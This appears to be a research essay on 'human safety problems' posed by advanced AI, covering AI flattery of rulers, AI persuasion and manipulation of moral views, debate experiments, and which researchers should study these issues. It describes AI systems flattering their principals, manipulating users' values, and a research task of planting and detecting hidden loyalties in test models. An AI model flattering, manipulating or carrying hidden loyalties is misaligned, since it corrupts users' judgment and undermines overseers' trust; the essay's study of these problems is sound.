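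Economists have since explained why even honest organisations produce yes-men. Canice Prendergast (1993) showed that subordinates who are judged partly by whether their findings match their manager's own impressions have a reason to report what they think the manager believes. Training an AI on users' approval creates much the same incentive. Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern (2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues became more confident in their own judgement and were slower to change strategy when their companies did badly.

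A developer can measure how often a model flatters people and retrain it, which nobody could do with a courtier. But courtiers had rivals who wanted to expose them. The emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri in AD 26 and left Rome largely to Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who controlled much of what reached him. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a warning by a trusted slave, and in 31 he had Sejanus executed. A ruler who gets all his information through one AI can't receive such a warning unless he has deliberately kept another way for people to reach him.

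An AI's flattery is also harder to detect by looking for a motive. A courtier who praises every decision probably wants land or a promotion, but an AI may do the same without any motive, and a user who looks for one and doesn't find it may conclude that the praise is sincere.

### The certain and the uncertain

Wei Dai pointed out in 2018 that people who are sure of their values would find it much easier to protect them from persuasion. They can tell their AI to block every message that might change those values, even if all they want is to promote the glory of their god or make the universe as complicated as possible. Dai couldn't do that, because he thought he still had a lot to learn about morality, and blocking all new arguments would stop him from learning it. He admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people with fixed values like these, especially if they were trying to manipulate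 him.

Suppose a person encounters 100 arguments a year that could change their moral views, 90 sound and 10 manipulative (the numbers are invented). Their AI blocks nine of the manipulative arguments but also, by mistake, nine of the sound ones. Over 20 years, the person will hear 20 manipulative arguments and miss 180 sound ones. A dogmatic neighbour who blocks every argument will hear no manipulative ones and won't regret missing the sound ones. If some uncertain people are misled each year and no dogmatic people ever reconsider, the dogmatic will make up a growing share of the population without having better arguments.

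Rohin Shah hoped that people's own AI systems would protect them. He thought a single rogue system would have few chances to manipulate anyone if most of the powerful AI in the world served its users faithfully. Dai replied that a faithful AI could also manipulate people. If Alice would gain by manipulating Bob, an AI loyal to her will help her do it.

Bob would have an AI too, and Shah suggested it might be able to defend him if it were about as capable as Alice's. He conceded that defence could be much harder than attack, and said he was confused about the subject and needed to think more. He preferred to solve the problem by persuading the people who operate AI systems to be cautious, because an AI that protected people against its operators' wishes would be hard to design and nobody would want to use it.

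Dai also worried that Bob might not care about manipulation, in which case an AI that shared his priorities wouldn't try very hard to prevent it. Even a careful AI, Dai added, might not know which questions it could safely ask Bob. It could hardly help him if it avoided every question that might influence his values, but asking too freely might corrupt them by accident.

The conspiracy experiments partly support Shah. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to below its level before the first conversation. In another experiment, telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A second AI also helped Brooks escape his delusion.

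In all these cases, however, the defender could check the facts. An AI can find evidence about whether the American government staged the Moon landings. But there may be no answer to look up about whether a future society should create billions of happy digital minds, so Bob's AI could not easily tell whether Alice's argument was manipulative or merely new to him. Shah's defence is therefore more likely to work against lies than against the bad moral arguments that mostly worried Dai.

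### How far the old remedies still work

AI persuasion has so far worsened an old failing of the public rather than created a new one. AI can reply with 300 words within a second, which no human canvasser can do, but people respond to its arguments and apparent evidence as they always have. Opponents can still answer back, and corrections still work, but this remedy depends on both sides having access to equally good AI. If they rent it from the same company, that company can decide which positions its models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn. Labeling messages as AI-written is unlikely to be enough, since experiments have not found that labels make them less persuasive.

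The flattery of principals also works in a familiar way, and the usual remedy is to keep advisers who are free to disagree. Rulers have never much liked this remedy, but many had to put up with it because they needed the people who disagreed with them. For a ruler who needed nobody, flattery would still be an old failing, but the remedy would be gone, or would at least work only if the ruler chose to be contradicted.

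A deliberate attack on a principal could be worse than either. An adversary with a 1 per cent chance of success in each conversation has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300, if the attempts are independent and the principal never becomes suspicious. Human spies and confidence tricksters have relied on persistence for centuries, and the usual precautions, such as requiring a second person to approve important orders, would still help unless the adversary persuaded that person too. If AI found arguments that worked on almost everyone, the second person would be no protection, and this would be a new failure. Experiments so far have found no evidence of such arguments, though they would probably have missed them.

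Shutting out unwelcome ideas is much older than AI. From the 1630s until the 1850s, Japan's rulers banned Christianity, forbade their subjects to travel abroad and confined Dutch traders to a small island in Nagasaki harbour. Yet some families practised Christianity in secret for more than two centuries, and some people read Dutch books on medicine and astronomy. Ideas got through because people had to enforce the policy, and people can be bribed, curious or lazy. An AI that screened every message before its user saw it might let no unwelcome ideas through.

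## Who is well placed to study these problems

In 2018 Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano agreed with Wei Dai that human safety problems deserved attention, but neither planned to work on them. Both thought they could do more good with their technical work, which would be a reason not to work on these problems even if they were good at it. They did not say that alignment researchers know too little about politics and psychology.

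### The exchanges of 2018

Shah expected the remedies to change mostly what people do, rather than how AI works. He considered two extreme cases. In the first, the people who operate AI systems agree that moral questions are hard and that humanity needs to make progress on them. An AI that sincerely tries to help them would help with that too, for instance by raising arguments they had missed. In the second, the operators see no need for moral progress, and Shah was very pessimistic that anyone could build an AI that would bring it about anyway. Because the outcome depended so heavily on what operators believed, he called this a problem of social coordination. He favoured more public writing about what people should do once they have very powerful AI.

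Dai asked why the same faith in coordination didn't make alignment less urgent. If people can agree not to use AI in ways that corrupt them, they could presumably also agree to delay AI until researchers had made it safe. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, whereas people had not yet formed habits for using advanced AI. He also thought people more easily accept limits on things they don't have yet. Dai then asked whether that argument would have seemed equally good before anyone was seriously developing AI. The question is awkward for Shah because people could have agreed on limits then and didn't.

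Dai also thought some remedies might be technical. An AI that was as good at philosophy as at engineering could tell its user whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a persuasive moral argument was also sound. If building such an AI is too difficult, Dai wanted people to try hard enough to show this, because he thought nobody could otherwise persuade governments to accept alternatives that require large sacrifices, such as delaying AI. He expected that alignment researchers would have to be the first to try. He added that AI researchers have a moral responsibility for problems their work creates. Shah accepted this but checked that Dai didn't mean it as a reason for Shah himself to change course. Dai said he didn't, though he thought Shah had other reasons to.

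Christiano's reasons were more personal. He worked on *intent alignment*, which means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. He was one of the main people developing what he regarded as the most plausible approach, and he had intuitions about it that he could not easily pass on. His point that human failings need quite different remedies from security flaws also suggests that a machine-learning researcher's skills would be less useful for addressing those failings. Dai worried that ruling out people like Christiano might exclude almost everyone qualified to work on these problems.

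Christiano's answer doesn't exclude that many people. A student who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning has no hard-won intuitions to waste. But Dai identified a real danger, because if every established researcher reasons this way, nobody will start the new field. Career incentives make this more likely. Shah mentioned that papers on the subject felt harder to publish, so the fact that few alignment researchers work on it is poor evidence that they would be bad at it.

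### Comparative advantage

Shah and Christiano both appealed to *comparative advantage*. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less of their other valuable work to do it than anyone else would, even if others are better at the task. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because she could spend that time on surgery.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a year a technical researcher can produce either 10 units of alignment work or 2 units of human-safety work, and a social scientist can produce either 1 unit of alignment work or 4 units of human-safety work. Now suppose AI makes conditions so unfamiliar that much of the social scientist's training is useless.

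| Researcher | Alignment work in a year | Human-safety work in a year | Alignment work lost per unit of human-safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Social scientist | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Social scientist who has lost half the value of their training | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Social scientist who has lost 95 per cent of it | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

In the third row, the social scientist is no better at human-safety work than the technical researcher but should still be the one to do it, because the researcher is much better at alignment work. When the researcher does alignment and the social scientist does human safety, they produce 10 units of alignment work and 2 of human-safety work. If they swap, they still produce 2 units of human-safety work but only 1 of alignment work.

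In general, the social scientist keeps the comparative advantage as long as

$$\frac{a_s}{h_s} < \frac{a_t}{h_t}$$

where *a* is the alignment work each could do in a year, *h* is the human-safety work, and the subscripts stand for the social scientist and the technical researcher. With these numbers, novelty would have to cut the social scientist's 4 units to below 0.2 to reverse the advantage. It would have to cut them even further if unfamiliar conditions also made the technical researcher less productive, as they probably would.

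Technical researchers already have so much else to do that this is a serious problem for anyone who argues they should have a larger role because these problems are new. It isn't enough to show that historians and psychologists no longer start with an advantage.

The example leaves out how many people already work on each problem, which can change the answer. The first few researchers in a field usually make the easiest discoveries, so each additional person tends to add less. Suppose 500 people work on alignment and 20 on human safety, the two problems are equally important, and the value of a unit of work is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. A technical researcher's year is then worth 10/500, or 0.02, in alignment and 2/20, or 0.1, in human safety. She would do five times as much good by switching, even though she is much better at alignment.

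If others followed her, the benefit of switching would shrink. After about 67 people had moved, leaving 433 in alignment and 87 in human safety, the next person would do equally well in either. But if human safety were only a fifth as important as alignment, nobody would have had a reason to move. Whether Shah and Christiano chose well therefore depends partly on how neglected and how important the problem is. Christiano described his disagreement with Dai as a mild one about quantities of this kind.

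Recruiting a social scientist who could also produce 2 units would add just as much to human safety without taking anyone away from alignment. Few political scientists would otherwise be doing alignment research, so recruiting one would mean losing the work they would have done on elections or civil wars. Recruiting also takes money and somebody to explain the problem, which is one reason Dai expected alignment researchers to come first.

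### How people studied nuclear war before there had been one

By 1949 two hostile countries had nuclear weapons, which had never happened before. Social scientists, rather than physicists, did much of the work on how such countries could avoid destroying each other, so a lack of precedent doesn't make social scientists useless.

In November 1945 the economist Jacob Viner argued that the atomic bomb might help keep the peace, because a country that attacked first could still expect retaliation. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist who had written about how inventions such as steam power changed naval warfare, developed the idea in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

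Much of the later theory came from RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. It began with engineers and mathematicians, but John Williams, one of the mathematicians, pushed it to hire social scientists, and in 1947 it held a conference to find some. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic, led a RAND study of American bomber bases overseas, which found that a surprise attack could destroy many of the bombers on the ground. He and his colleagues concluded that a country deters its enemies only with the weapons that would survive an attack. The physicist Herman Kahn studied how a nuclear war might be fought and survived.

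The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a country could make anyone believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared nuclear deterrence to the ancient practice of exchanging hostages, in which each side behaves because the other holds someone it can't bear to lose. Someone who already understood this kind of bargaining had an advantage in studying deterrence, even though the weapons were new.

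The strategists also made serious mistakes, despite their technical brilliance. John von Neumann, one of the century's greatest mathematicians and a founder of game theory, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. In the late 1950s many strategists feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it actually had fewer than the United States. From 1965 American officials applied ideas about gradual pressure and signalling to the bombing of North Vietnam, whose government did not give in.

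A deeper fault was that the theory usually treated each country as one calm, well-informed person. The political scientist Scott Sagan documented many counterexamples in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin rang the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, thinking war had started. Sociologists who studied accidents in complicated organisations would have found this much less surprising than game theorists did.

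Political scientists and psychologists did the most to correct deterrence theory. Alexander George and Richard Smoke compared it with eleven crises in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), and Robert Jervis drew on psychology to explain how leaders misread one another's threats. The early theorists had neglected evidence from ordinary politics, which was useful even though no ordinary war resembled a nuclear one.

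None of this proves that deterrence theory was right, because luck may be part of the reason nobody has fought a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons also changed what leaders could do without altering their minds, so the comparison fits a ruler with a machine army much better than it fits a person who has been thinking for 4,000 years.

Governments also needed technical experts throughout. When the nuclear powers began discussing a test ban in 1958, seismologists had to work out whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Diplomats needed seismologists to help settle what to inspect, but had to negotiate how many inspectors a suspicious government would let in.

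### How well experts forecast politics

Social scientists might understand the past without being able to predict much. From the 1980s to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to estimate the probability of future events, such as the fall of a government. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that their more than 80,000 estimates were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no more accurate about their own regions than experts on other subjects were.

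The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Those who explained everything with one big idea made less accurate forecasts than those who drew on several ideas and doubted all of them. They did worst when predicting the distant future of their own speciality, which gives anyone with a general theory of AI and power a reason to doubt their own long-range forecasts.

Tetlock's findings are a good reason to distrust a specialist on dictators who claims to know what a president with robot soldiers would do in 2040, but a poor reason to ask a machine-learning researcher instead. At best, the researcher would forecast politics about as well as Tetlock's experts did outside their specialties. At worst, the researcher would do no better than the undergraduates he briefed for a short time, who did clearly worse than the experts. Expertise can also be useful for more than prediction. For example,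 doctors can't say which of their patients will have a heart attack next year, but they know how to reduce the risk.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, he and his colleagues identified amateurs who forecast much better than their peers and many professionals. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then researchers at OpenAI, describe these "superforecasters" in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). The superforecasters stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams, and brief training in probability still improved ordinary people's forecasts one to two years later. But most questions in the tournament were about the following year or so, and human safety problems may take decades to appear.

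Technical knowledge helps with questions about the technology itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and the experts said 8.6 per cent. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, but someone who relied only on good general forecasters would have had less warning.

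### Calls for social scientists

Irving and Askell wanted help with the biases and limited knowledge of the people who rate an AI system's answers during training. One proposed method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win. If judges are good enough, they will reach answers they could not have found alone, but if they are too biased, the AI systems will learn to exploit their biases.

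AI systems could not yet hold such debates in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters too. This would let social scientists run the experiments without knowing any machine learning. In an informal trial with computer scientists as debaters, even the layperson present picked the liar, because the honest debater hadn't noticed a misunderstanding about the question. In another game, two players argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The honest player usually won, but a judge could ruin the experiment by asking both players to list details very quickly, because people find it hard to invent lies at that speed and an AI might not. Irving and Askell saw such problems as a reason to work with people who design experiments for a living, and they announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to do this work.

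Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) have since had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. This is good evidence about questions with answers somebody can check, but the moral arguments that worry Dai don't have answers that can be checked in this way.

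Irving and Askell expected research on judges to stay useful because "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That assumption is reasonable for people who judge debates today, but it would not hold for people who had been sped up, copied or mentally enhanced. Their paper therefore makes a stronger case for having social scientists study persuasion than for having them study people changed in these ways.

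Other researchers want help with politics. Ngo (2025) argued in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* that people who worry about AI now have enough influence over companies and governments to do great harm by mistake. Some of them, he wrote, want central control over AI because they fear that anyone will be able to build a biological weapon, while others want to spread AI widely because they fear that a few people will control it. Each remedy makes the other danger worse. Ngo compared the task of avoiding both to writing the US Constitution, which was meant to prevent both anarchy and tyranny, and suggested that AI itself might help governments check their own power.

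The talk also shows how easily a technical researcher can go wrong in this area, which Ngo admitted was far outside his expertise. He said regulation was basically the reason the American economy had grown by 55 per cent since 2000 while the European Union's had grown by 35 per cent. Someone replied that the American population had grown by about 20 per cent and the European by 5 per cent. At the European rate of population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36 per cent, so the difference in population growth accounts for almost all of the gap that Ngo attributed to regulation.

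Ngo also presented decentralised control over information as Elon Musk's aim. After forum members objected, he agreed that he should have distinguished more carefully between a group's political platform and what he thought its members really wanted. Another member, Raemon, agreed with many of Ngo's points but didn't think the post argued convincingly for its conclusion. Ngo's mistakes strengthen the case for better political thinking, because an economist or a political scientist would probably have caught them.

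David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made a related case in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. A company bears the whole cost of making its AI safer, but everyone shares the benefit, so it will spend too little. Krueger didn't think alignment would solve this. He asked his audience to imagine everybody waking up a thousand times smarter. Many would immediately start exploiting weaknesses in laws and customs that they couldn't find before, even though nobody's values had changed. He thought technical researchers should do more work that supports governance. He also said that researchers who study AI ethics, including fairness and accountability, already had much of the relevant expertise, and that his own colleagues hardly knew their work.

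Krueger also argued against expecting too much from experts of any kind, since scientists have agreed about climate change for about 40 years and governments have still not dealt with it.

### Whether more research would help

In his 2025 post on legible and illegible problems, Dai argued that solving a well-understood problem can do harm. If the leaders of an AI company won't release a system while they know of a serious fault, fixing that fault brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems they don't know about. Dai thought that making an obscure problem understandable doesn't have this drawback and is almost as valuable as solving the problem.

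If he is right, human safety problems need good explainers at least as much as researchers. Historians and political scientists would then have an advantage whether or not their findings still hold, because a minister who may never understand distributional shift will already know what a coup is. Calling a danger old may make it easier to explain, but it may also suggest that the danger is already under control.

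Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back once they know of a problem, and several commenters doubted that leaders do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a contract of up to $200 million with Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* had lost all faith in making decision-makers understand. In this commenter's view, companies and governments will adopt only the alignment research that serves them, and since they don't necessarily need most people, most people will fare very badly. This is the winning-coalition argument again. If it's correct, a leader could understand the danger perfectly and still be content with it, so the people worth informing are the soldiers, voters and judges who stand to lose their influence.

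Michael Dickens is more pessimistic still in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. He lists dangers that would remain even if AI did what people wanted, including malevolent rulers and moral mistakes. He argues that direct research will not solve them if transformative AI arrives within ten years, since philosophers have made little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years. He adds that solving one would not be enough, because any of the others could still be catastrophic. He considers using human-level AI to do the philosophy, but expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. He therefore prefers a pause in developing the most advanced AI, though he doubts anyone can achieve one.

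One reply to Dickens was that if people can solve these problems, AI systems as capable as people should be able to solve them too. They may be able to, but that doesn't mean anyone will use the answers. As Dickens notes, moral philosophers overwhelmingly think factory farming is wrong, and it continues.

Dickens treats very different problems alike. A country doesn't need a complete theory of ethics, which may be centuries away, to forbid a single person from commanding its entire robot army. Lawyers have long written limits on military command, though philosophers still disagree about ethics. A pause would also need its own research. Governments would have to solve the engineering problem of detecting a rival's hidden data centres and the diplomatic problem of agreeing on what to do about them.

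### Tasks for different kinds of researcher

Some of the work clearly belongs to one kind of researcher, but much of it needs both.

| Task | Technical skill | Social science or law |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether an AI system is secretly loyal to someone | Planting hidden loyalties in test models and trying to detect them | Little |
| Limit how fast an official's AI can act | Hardware that nobody can secretly alter | Little, until people decide who holds the keys |
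| Find out whether power changes people or only reveals them | Little | Comparing similar people who did and didn't gain power |
| Decide how copied people should vote | Little | Constitutional law and political theory |
| Decide what an AI soldier does when a court and a president disagree | Training the system and testing it in unusual situations | Constitutional law and the history of coups |
| Measure whether an AI adviser changes its user's values over several years | Control over how the adviser behaves | Long-term experiments and good measures of values |
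| Learn which moral questions people can answer reliably | Dividing a large question into smaller ones | The psychology of judgement |

Social scientists can do much of the work on whether power changes people without any AI. Candidates who barely win an election are much like those who barely lose, so later differences are probably due to holding office. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2009) used this method to study British politicians in *MPs for Sale?* Conservative candidates who narrowly won a seat in Parliament died almost twice as rich as those who narrowly lost, while Labour candidates gained little from winning. The study measured wealth rather than morals, and a seat in Parliament gives only modest power. But researchers could use the same comparison to study how office affects honesty or willingness to listen to criticism.

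Technical researchers are well suited to help with the last task. If people are as unreliable outside familiar conditions as Dai thinks, an AI could not safely ask its operator to approve a plan to reorganise the whole economy. Dai suggested that it would have to find smaller questions that the person could answer sensibly, then work out what the answers implied about the plan. Machine-learning researchers know how to divide a problem this way, and psychologists know how the wording of a question can change the answer. Another participant in the 2018 discussions proposed looking for human counterparts to the known failures of machine-learning systems. Psychologists could identify which of these counterparts they had already studied under another name.

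Research on persuasion already combines psychology and machine learning. Thomas Costello, who led the experiments on conspiracy theories, is a psychologist, and his co-author Kellin Pelrine is a machine-learning researcher. A team like theirs could test whether any argument works on almost everyone, but it would have to be careful, because finding one would create a weapon. Biologists who study dangerous viruses have faced this problem for years and might give better advice on it than psychologists or machine-learning researchers.

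Dai sees AI as an opportunity as well as a danger, since it might strengthen existing safeguards, such as moral reflection, or take power from people who are probably unsafe. Technical researchers would have to show that an AI was safer than the people it replaced. Political scientists would want to know who would build it, and who could take the power back if it turned out not to be safer.
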